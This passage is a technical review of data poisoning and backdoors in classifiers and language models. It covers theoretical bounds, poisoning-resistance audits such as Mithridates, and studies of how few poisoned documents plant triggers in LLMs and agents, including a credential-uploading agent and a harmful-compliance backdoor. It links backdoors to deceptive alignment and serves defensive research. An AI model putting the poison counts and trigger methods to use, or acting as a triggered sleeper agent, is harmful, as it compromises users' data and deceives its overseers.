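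*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) analyses the closest game in which the attacker can change only the training data. Christiano and colleagues adapted their voting argument from this paper. The attacker knows which test input to target and can replace a share η of the training examples. If some function in the class fits the clean distribution perfectly, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is of order dη. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, that is 1%, ignoring constants. The formula has the same form as before, but η limits changes to the data, and a small η doesn't ensure a small ε, which limits changes to the model's behaviour.

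The guarantee is weaker if no function in the class fits perfectly, for instance because some clean emails have wrong labels. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that poisoning can then increase the error beyond that of the best function in the class by an amount of order √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the same example this is 10% instead of 1%. Achieving this rate requires a randomised learner, but for any such learner Chornomaz and colleagues construct another whose guarantee is at least as good even if the attacker sees its random bits before choosing the poison. A published seed is therefore not always a weakness, although ordinary training doesn't automatically have this property.

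Conversely, an attacker who wins Christiano and colleagues' game may be unable to produce the same function by poisoning. In the circuit proof, the attacker writes f* directly, but a poisoner can only choose data for the training algorithm. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* points out that the obfuscation result doesn't apply when the trigger rule enters training only through labels, because training can then install only learnable rules.

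The paper tests this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs are lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determines which lists are triggers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models learned a rule about one secret position in the list, distinguishing new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy. A defender who trained on the same number of labelled examples recovered the rule with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both attacker and defender stayed at about 50%, the chance level. The attacker's models still reached 82–87% on their own training examples because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

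In these experiments, the defender tries to recover the trigger rule from thousands of correctly labelled triggers. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game has no such examples and must judge a single input. The result also doesn't cover poisoned data in which both the inputs and their labels depend on the secret.

### Correcting the answer at run time

Some run-time defences don't need a random trigger because they correct the answer without deciding whether the input is suspicious. In their MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML*, Alam and Saalmann (2026) illustrate this with a calculator that gives wrong sums for a few secret inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number r, asks for (x + r) + (y − r), repeats this with new values of r and takes the most common result. An attacker who sabotaged x + y gains nothing, because the user never enters x and y themselves.

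A similar method works for polynomials over a finite field. For a polynomial of degree k, the user evaluates the model at k + 1 random points on a line through the input and uses the results to reconstruct the value at the input. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(k + 1)) of all inputs, each attempt gives the right answer with probability at least two thirds, whichever input the attacker targeted.

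*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to data close to a linear function or polynomial over the real numbers. It also shows that no such repair can be faster than learning a clean model from scratch for every possible data distribution, so the defender has to know something about the data's structure. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any usable structure of this kind.

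### Defence without learning

In its research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography*, the UK AI Security Institute asks for a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. Nobody appears to have published an answer as of December 2026. The random functions above are not a natural class, and researchers don't know whether small decision trees are hard to learn from random examples.

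Christiano and colleagues want defences that don't rely on learning because they study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. If ordinary training produced that behaviour, training another model might reproduce it. An owner whose only inputs come from a poisoned dataset has a similar problem, because relearning from inputs that include triggers can bring the backdoor back.

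Their suggested candidate is the class of shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This class is not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, but researchers don't know whether it is efficiently defendable. One possible defence is to write the circuit as a formula and check whether the input causes an unusual combination of signals at any gate. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this check. It differs from the original on only one input, yet each possible combination of signals occurs at every gate on at least one eighth of random inputs. An equivalent formula does expose a rare combination, so a defence might have to rewrite the formula before checking it.

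## Measuring how much poison a training pipeline withstands

The owner of an ordinary image classifier can rarely rely on the guarantees described so far, because they cover too little poison or too few kinds of trigger. But the owner can plant a backdoor in a copy of the training data, train as usual and measure how much poison the backdoor needs to work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov developed this experiment into an auditing method called Mithridates, which measures the resistance of a training pipeline, meaning the data, code and settings that produce a model. They built on the finding in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) that an attack's success depends strongly on the training settings.

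### The poisoning curve

Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the target answer. Let a(p) be the backdoor accuracy when a share p of the training data carries the trigger and the target label. A poisoning curve plots a(p) against p. It starts at the clean baseline, rises steeply once there is enough poison for the model to learn the backdoor, and then levels off, though not always at 100%.

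The resistance point is the curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. As a simpler alternative, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest the share at which backdoor accuracy is midway between its lowest and highest values:

(a(0) + a(1))/2.

However, their printed formula, (a(1) − a(0))/2, gives half the difference between the two values. If the curve runs from 10% to 100%, the midpoint is 55%, but the formula gives 45%. If the curve runs from 50% to 100%, as it might with two labels, the formula gives 25%, which the curve never reaches. Their text describes the midpoint, so the midpoint is the version to use. The printed formula would be correct for the lift over the clean baseline, because that lift starts at zero.

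The midpoint also doesn't depend on whether the horizontal axis is linear or logarithmic. For a(p) = p²/(p² + c²), the midpoint is at p = c on both axes, while the inflection point is at about 0.58c on a linear axis and at c on a logarithmic one.

At the midpoint of this curve, the backdoor already works on half of the triggered inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov themselves note that even occasional misbehaviour can be harmful, for instance in a self-driving car. For an owner who can tolerate a success rate of only 5%, the relevant share is where the curve reaches 5%, which is 0.23c in this example.

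### A stand-in for unknown attacks

Each trigger has its own poisoning curve, and the owner doesn't know which trigger an attacker will use. The audit therefore uses a stand-in backdoor that is very easy to learn. Its trigger is a block of random noise covering 5% of the input, and its target is a common label.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect any realistic attack to need more poison than this. Attackers usually want a faint trigger, plausible labels or a complex behaviour, and each makes the backdoor harder to learn. A larger trigger would need less poison, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider such attacks pointless because patches covering 2–10% of an image can already fool a model trained on clean data.

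They call the result an empirical lower bound and do not prove it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* shows that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor some models. The argument about large triggers is also open to dispute. Designing a patch that fools a clean-trained model usually requires access to that model or a similar one, whereas Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor without either. The argument also limits only the trigger on test inputs, but Flynn and colleagues showed that an attacker can use a stronger trigger in training than at test time, which the stand-in doesn't cover.

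Before adding any poison, the owner checks whether the noise pattern already makes the model give the target label. This could happen by chance or because someone has planted the same trigger. If it does, the owner generates another pattern.

### Finding more resistant settings

The full procedure has four stages:

1. Search for settings that give high accuracy on ordinary inputs. The researchers trained 99 models for this.
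2. Measure the resistance point by training 27 models, with poisoned shares rising from 0.001% to 1%.
3. Poison twice the share found in stage 2 and search for settings that keep ordinary accuracy high and backdoor accuracy low. This took 360 models.
4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings, using another 27 models.

If the third stage used too little poison, the model wouldn't learn the backdoor under any settings, so the search couldn't distinguish between them. If it used too much, only settings that badly reduce ordinary accuracy would prevent the backdoor.

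The search produces a range of compromises between high ordinary accuracy and low backdoor accuracy. If the software can optimise only one number, the owner can have it maximise α times ordinary accuracy minus (1 − α) times backdoor accuracy. An owner willing to lose up to 3 points of ordinary accuracy to reduce backdoor accuracy from 100% to zero would set α to 100/103, or about 0.97.

The four stages require training 513 models. For CIFAR-10, this takes about 77 hours on one graphics processor, at 8 to 10 minutes per model. The second stage alone is enough for an audit and takes about four hours.

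These are the results for the stand-in backdoor. The numbers of examples are calculated from the reported shares.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned examples | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST, pictures of clothing | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 3.4 times |
| CelebA, smiling or not | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 3.9 times |
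| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 5.3 times |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 2.5 times |
| RTE, whether one text implies another | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 | 3.9 times |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report a three- to fivefold gain in resistance, with accuracy falling by 1.3 to 3.3 points. On CIFAR-10, the original pipeline's resistance point was only three images out of 50,000.

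They also tested four more realistic attacks on CIFAR-10, after strengthening each one so that it needed less poison.

| Attack | Resistance point | Poisoned images | Increase | Accuracy cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pixel | 0.194% → 0.588% | 97 → 294 | 3.0 times | 2.5 points |
| Clean labels | 0.018% → 0.066% | 9 → 33 | 3.7 times | 3.5 points |
| Moving pattern of varying size | 0.256% → 0.776% | 128 → 388 | 3.0 times | 3.1 points |
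| Two target labels | 0.053% → 0.143% | 27 → 72 | 2.7 times | 3.3 points |

All four attacks needed more poison than the stand-in, as expected from the argument, but this is a small sample from one dataset. Resistance to them increased less than resistance to the stand-in, so the headline figure for CIFAR-10 overstates the benefit against these attacks.

Larger gains in resistance reduce accuracy much more. Raising the stand-in's resistance point by a factor of 9.3 reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.3% to 74.5%, and raising it by a factor of 104 reduced accuracy to 46.9%. The settings that produced the 104-fold increase raised resistance to the single-pixel attack only 49.5-fold.

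Average accuracy can also hide damage to rare classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, the more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. Settings that keep a model from learning from a few poisoned examples can have the same effect on a few genuine ones. They suggest collecting more balanced data or adding fairness as a third goal in the search.

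Changing the network's design as well as its training settings may reduce the drop in accuracy. In a small trial on FashionMNIST, a search over both raised the resistance point by a factor of 6.9 and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

### Why regularisation helps

The search covered the learning rate, batch size and similar settings, along with simple regularisation such as random label noise. No single setting had a dominant effect on resistance on CIFAR-10, but the spam filter with one unused weight shows why regularisation can help.

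Suppose the filter's weights are (1, 0, w₃), with only w₃ still to be learned. Training minimises the average squared error plus a penalty λw₃². The dataset has n emails, of which m are copies of the marked message (−0.8, 0.3, 5) with a desired score of 1. Ordinary mail doesn't affect w₃, so the best value is

w₃ = 9m/(25m + nλ).

The marked message gets through once w₃ exceeds 0.16, which requires m > 0.032·nλ. With 10,000 emails, the attacker needs more than 32 poisoned emails if λ = 0.1 and more than 320 if λ = 1. If the owner doubles the dataset, the required number doubles when λ stays fixed but doesn't change when the owner also halves λ. In this example, whether the attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number of poisoned emails therefore depends on how the penalty scales with the dataset.

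*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) derives a similar formula for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and serves as a model of very wide neural networks. The poison changes the model's score on a triggered input by an amount proportional to m/(nλ + km), where k is a poisoned example's similarity to itself. The effect reaches half its maximum when the poisoned share m/n equals λ/k, so the share needed rises in proportion to the penalty λ. The proof assumes that the poisoned examples are nearly identical and that clean examples have negligible influence on the change.

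*Backdoor Learning Curves* measures how readily a model learns a backdoor without varying the number of poisoned examples. It varies the weight β that training gives them, minimising

(loss on clean examples) + β · (loss on poisoned examples) + λ · (penalty).

As β rises from 0 to 1, the loss on triggered test inputs falls, and a steeper fall means the model learns the backdoor more easily. For linear classifiers and other convex models, an owner can calculate the slope at β = 0 from the clean-trained model and the poisoned examples, and so compare settings without training a poisoned model for each one.

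In experiments on pairs of image classes, stronger regularisation gave flatter curves. Some settings combined high ordinary accuracy with a weak backdoor, but fewer did so when the trigger was stronger.

The paper also tracks how the weights change as β rises, measuring the weight vector's length and its change in direction, ν = ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the old and new vectors. Linear classifiers' weights grew as they learned the backdoor, which explains why a penalty on large weights slows that learning. More flexible classifiers could learn it without their weights growing this way. The change in weights can also be small. In the original spam example, moving from weights (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.25) lets all marked spam through but increases the length by only 3% and gives ν = 0.015.

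The slope is less useful for deep networks, where the direct calculation is unstable. The paper instead estimates it by retraining with a small β and rescales it so that 1 means the fastest possible learning. For ResNet-18 trained for ten passes through the data, the estimate at β = 0.01 was 0.9955 with both 5% and 15% poison, but the backdoor's success rate rose from 42% to 88%. The success rate also varied with model size, reaching 72% for the larger ResNet-50 with 5% poison.

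Results from linear models may also overstate the resistance of neural networks, which can learn a feature that detects the trigger. The formulas of Seddik and Seddik imply that, for a model with 93% clean accuracy and a target attack success rate of 90%, an audit based on a linear model would overestimate the trigger strength an attacker needs by a factor of about 4 when 1% of the attacked class is poisoned, and about 13 when 0.01% is poisoned.

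### The trade-off with accuracy

Granziol also studies a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. In kernel ridge regression, a stronger penalty reduces the effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely the model can fit its training labels. Granziol's theorem also states that the error on the training data must rise, but the proof in the appendix doesn't establish this because it assumes that every eigenvalue of the kernel falls while their sum stays constant, which is impossible. Less capacity to fit the training data doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on new inputs either, so the theorem doesn't show that every defence must reduce ordinary accuracy.

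The image experiments do show a trade-off, however. These are the results with 2% poison:

| Penalty strength | Passes through the data | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 90 | 80.9% | 82.1% |
| 30,000 | 90 | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 450 | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 450 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With the strongest penalty, longer training recovered 3.9 points of accuracy but raised the attack success rate from about 7% to 71%. These results nearly matched those of shorter training with the middle penalty. An audit therefore applies only to the training length it tested. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained their CIFAR-10 models for just ten passes, so their figure of three images may not hold for longer training.

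### Adaptive attackers and chance

The audit assumes that the attacker controls only the data. This assumption is less likely to hold in federated learning, where participants train on their own devices and send model updates to a central server, because a malicious participant can choose its own training settings. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, criticise Mithridates for not covering attackers who adapt in this way.

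One study varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for honest and malicious participants. Raising the honest participants' rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest backdoor accuracy the attackers could reach by 52, 41 and 32 percentage points for three attacks, but by only 4 for the fourth. A rate of 0.2 improved resistance with about the same ordinary accuracy as 0.05. The right settings can therefore help even against attackers who adapt, but testing this requires varying the attacker's settings too.

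Poison already in the owner's data could also affect an audit, because triggers may interfere with one another. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw no interference between different triggers in their tests, but Alex and colleagues' single-pixel trigger failed on its own and succeeded alongside other attacks.

Reporting resistance as a share of the training data can make comparisons between datasets misleading. ImageNet was the least resistant dataset in the audit by this measure, at 0.004%, but that is about 51 images, compared with three for CIFAR-10. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe another attack as an order of magnitude weaker than their stand-in because it needs 0.08% of a two-class version of CIFAR-10. If that version has 10,000 images, 0.08% is eight images, so the counts differ by less than a factor of three.

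The share of poisoned examples that a pipeline withstands on one dataset may also not apply after the dataset grows. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which studies models that learn to match images with text, 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million examples, although the share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned examples, the attack's success rate stayed high in datasets of up to about a million examples and declined in larger ones. An owner who expects the dataset to grow should repeat the audit at several dataset sizes and report both the number and the share of poisoned examples.

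When the resistance point is three images, the choice of images could matter a great deal. The audit picks them at random, as do most of the attacks that *BackdoorBench* surveys, but an attacker might find three that work better.

Chance differences between training runs add further uncertainty. In a single-seed test in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, attack success jumped from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. The midpoint of that rise could lie anywhere between 10 and 25 examples, and another seed might move it outside that range. If each of the 27 models in a Mithridates audit uses a different share of poisoned data, the audit has no repeated runs for estimating this uncertainty. Training five models at each share would take about 20 hours of processor time on CIFAR-10, and the owner could then report a range for the resistance point.

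## How many poisoned documents a language model withstands

The resistance point of an image classifier is fairly easy to read off a curve, because each triggered image either gets the target label or doesn't, and the owner trains the model once. A language model produces text, or commands if it operates software as an agent, and many different outputs can count as the behaviour the attacker wants. The same prompt can also get a different answer each time, and training has several stages. A count of poisoned documents therefore means little without the test for the behaviour, the number of answers sampled and the training stage at which the researchers tested the model.

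### Success rates for sampled text

When a backdoor has no single target label, researchers need a test that each output passes or fails. They may look for a particular command, run a language classifier or have another model grade the answer. The choice of test can determine whether an attack counts as successful. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor intended to make models comply with harmful requests. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo answered triggered requests with only the word "Sure". The attack nearly always succeeded if the test was for agreement, but nearly always failed if it was for harmful content.

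The answers are also random. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software usually draws from these probabilities. For one trained model, let r(x) be the probability that a single answer to the triggered prompt τ(x) passes the test. Then

success per sample = E[ r(x) ],

success in any of k samples = E[ 1 − (1 − r(x))^k ],

where E is an average over prompts. Each training run produces a different r(x), so chance differences between runs come on top of the randomness in sampling.

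Temperature controls how often a language model picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one. One backdoored agent in *SilentCall* gave the attacker's output on 99.7% of triggered requests at temperature zero but 58% at temperature 2.

Two samples from the same model often differ, so clean agreement can't require identical answers. Researchers can still measure the lift over the clean baseline.

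Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. They then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen data so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. If the poison is in the pretraining data, A(S_P) could mean either the model just after pretraining or the post-trained model that people use. A backdoor may be strong in one and weak in the other.

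### Gibberish from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. The main comparison used half of these models, each trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They ran each setting three times.

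The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says that researchers can measure gibberish straight after pretraining, but can measure many other behaviours reliably only after fine-tuning.

The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity. For an output of L tokens, this is

exp( −(1/L) · Σ ln p_i ),

where p_i is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it. A perplexity of 400 is what a model would have if it chose evenly among 400 tokens at every step. The researchers gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was then noticeably degraded.

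The table gives approximate values at or near the end of training, from Anthropic's charts.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity, 250 documents | Rise in perplexity, 500 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 | 355–460 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 | 355–460 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 | 355–460 |
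| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 | 355–460 |

No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly, so the larger models were no more resistant. The resistance point for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250 documents at every size.

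The rise in perplexity compares the poison-trained model's text with and without the trigger, so it isn't the lift over the clean baseline. The trigger may raise perplexity even in a model that has learned no backdoor. In Anthropic's charts for the 600-million-parameter models, triggered text starts at a perplexity of about 200–350, against 25–50 without the trigger, and falls to about 50–100 before the backdoor appears. The runs with 100 documents serve as a rough baseline for the rest of training, because the perplexity of their triggered text never climbed again. The trigger alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the later rise in runs where the backdoor appeared.

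The average can also hide how the damage is spread across outputs. A rise of 50 could mean that every output got somewhat worse, or that perplexity rose by 500 on one output in ten and stayed normal on the rest. A backdoor that produces fluent text, such as a false claim or a working command, would barely raise perplexity.

In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more clean text. They learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution of the poison. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time, but this comparison covers only a fourfold range of clean data.

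The researchers tested a wider range of conditions with a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved checkpoints. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. Four fully poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate whether Pythia had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches.

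Those four batches held about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. Souly and colleagues found that poison is less efficient when many poisoned examples share a batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poison, so the number of poisoned examples alone may not be quite the right measure.

### Counts in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through post-training. The backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the attack success rate, with n examples in total and β of them poisoned:

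attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in one of 100,000 (0.03%). Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is unreliable for much larger datasets.

For every poisoned example, the dataset included one in which the model refuses a harmful request without the trigger. Only the number of harmless examples, such as ordinary questions and answers, varied independently. The experiment shows that these hardly dilute the backdoor, but it doesn't test whether extra refusals would, and the formula doesn't reflect this limit.

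The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings, as it did for image classifiers. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. *The 'Sure' Trap* reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for its own backdoor, using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

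*SilentCall* found a much higher threshold for an agent. Its agent handles requests normally until the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year, when it also starts issuing a command that uploads the user's credentials. The researchers fine-tuned an open Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model issued the command on at least 90% of 1,000 triggered requests at temperature zero. A model trained only on clean examples never issued it, so the lift equals the success rate.

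No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000. The results by share are less clear:

| Poisoned share | Runs | Runs that installed the backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
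| 65–100% | 4 | 4 |

The dip at 35–45%, which *SilentCall* treats as evidence that share doesn't determine whether a backdoor is installed, could easily be due to chance (6 of 17 runs against 22 of 48), and the overall trend is upward. Count and share are hard to separate here because the clean set varied only fourfold in size, so runs with more poison usually had a higher share too. The floor at 750 examples is better evidence that count matters.

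Every run made two passes through its data, so runs with more clean examples also had more training steps. The extra training may have offset some of the dilution. The clean examples also kept the command tied to its trigger.

The 90% cut-off affects the results near the threshold. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four training seeds gave success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Only the first two runs count as backdoored under the paper's rule, but the third model would still upload credentials on most triggered requests. The final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so an owner couldn't have used them to tell the runs apart. Four runs are too few to estimate how often training installs the backdoor. With two successes out of four, the 95% interval for that rate is about 7% to 93%.

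### An agent after the whole pipeline

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data and measured the backdoor in the finished agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. Clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run the attacker's script.

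One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, an ordinary string that a user's request might include. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The researchers drew 32 answers at temperature 0.7 for each of about 1,000 triggered prompts and checked whether each answer contained the command. The table shows results for the more effective of two kinds of poison, averaged over three training runs.

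| Trigger | Parameters | Success in any of 32 samples | Per-sample rate if every prompt were equally vulnerable | Measured per-sample rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
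| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The fourth column gives the success rate per attempt, r, calculated by assuming that r is the same for every prompt and run. For the largest model and the ordinary string, solving 1 − (1 − r)^32 = 0.927 gives an r of about 8%, but the measured rate is 50.9%. The rates differ because some prompts and runs are far more vulnerable than others. If every prompt had a rate of 50.9%, practically all of them would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but 7.3% never did.

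An any-of-32 rate of 92.7% is consistent with any per-sample rate from about 8% to 92.7%. The per-sample rate is lowest if the backdoor works equally often on every prompt, and highest if it always works on 92.7% of prompts and never on the others. The range is wide because a prompt on which the backdoor always works adds about as much to the any-of-32 rate as one on which it works a fifth of the time, but five times as much to the per-sample rate.

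The choice of measure can change whether a model counts as resistant. With the rare string as the trigger and a tolerance of 5%, the largest model is resistant if researchers count single samples (1.8%) but not if they count any success in 32 samples (10.5%). Hu and colleagues emphasise the second measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The per-sample rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how often a single triggered request will go wrong.

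Drawing more samples per prompt also raises the rate of false alarms. After post-training, the poisoned models issued the command without the trigger in at most 0.06% of samples, but for up to 1.0% of prompts, at least one of 32 samples contained it. A baseline must therefore use the same number of samples per prompt as the triggered test.

Hu and colleagues also trained one clean model of each size through the same pipeline. These models never issued the command on a triggered prompt, so the success rates above equal the lift. With no successes in about 1,000 prompts, a clean model's true any-of-32 rate is probably below 0.3%. The poisoned models matched the clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% for the largest size after pretraining, so capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

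### Before and after clean post-training

Hu and colleagues' post-training had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate example answers, including correct uses of commands. Preference training then taught it to favour safer answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving command-line tasks. For the largest model, the success rates changed as follows:

| Measured after | Ordinary string: any of 32 | Ordinary string: per sample | Rare string: any of 32 | Rare string: per sample |
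| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor far more active. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the prompt format, because a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned how a conversation with an agent is laid out and so rarely produces any command. Preference training changed almost nothing, and reinforcement learning slightly weakened only the rare-string backdoor.

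An audit straight after pretraining could therefore have missed this backdoor in some runs. With the ordinary string, the three runs had success rates of 1.3%, about 4% and 85% at that stage, and all exceeded 87% by the end. A low success rate after pretraining may mean that the model can't yet perform the task, so it isn't reliable evidence of resistance.

Souly and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the German backdoor. They fine-tuned backdoored models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples cut the attack success rate to almost zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned the backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 examples cut it to below 30%.

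The content of the clean data may explain the difference. Souly and colleagues' backdoor made the model answer in German, and their clean examples directly taught it not to. Hu and colleagues' clean examples taught the model to use commands well but never showed the trigger with a safe response. The studies also differ in their models and poison, so this explanation is untested. The kind of poison does matter. With Hu and colleagues' less effective kind, the largest model's final any-of-32 rate was 3.2% for the ordinary string and zero for the rare one.

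Further training on clean data can also remove a backdoor, even if the data doesn't address the backdoor's behaviour. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 harmless examples. In Pythia, continued pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor only slowly. The rate depended on how the poison had been spread across batches, although all the versions had worked almost perfectly at first.

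Souly and colleagues did not post-train the gibberish models, so the figure of 250 documents applies only to models straight after pretraining. The best evidence that such a backdoor can last comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which a gibberish backdoor survived post-training when as little as 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Those models had completed only 5% of a full pretraining run, which leaves open whether the backdoor would survive a full one.

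Both measurements are useful to a developer who releases models. The result after the whole pipeline applies to the finished product. The result for the pretrained model matters if the developer also publishes that model, because other people will post-train it on different data, and a backdoor that the developer's pipeline removed may survive theirs.

### How far the count rule extends

The case for measuring poisoning by the number of documents is strongest for simple behaviours that a model can learn from a few hundred examples. The evidence covers several model families, both pretraining and fine-tuning, and clean datasets that differ in size by up to a hundredfold. It also fits Manoj and Blum's theorem that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor when the model has spare capacity.

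Developers usually train on small batches of data, which offers a partial explanation. Each example in a batch of 32 has a weight of 1/32 in one training step, so a poisoned example gets the same weight per pass whether the dataset holds a thousand examples or a million. Extra clean data can weaken the backdoor only by undoing what the model learned from the poisoned examples, for instance by contradicting them.

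In full-batch training, each step averages over the whole dataset, so with a fixed number of steps, adding clean data reduces the weight of every poisoned example. Consistent with this, *Pick your Poison* (the 2026 paper on language models, not the 2023 paper of the same name) reports that doubling the ratio of clean data neutralised its attack under full-batch training but not under ordinary small-batch training. The count rule may therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the model.

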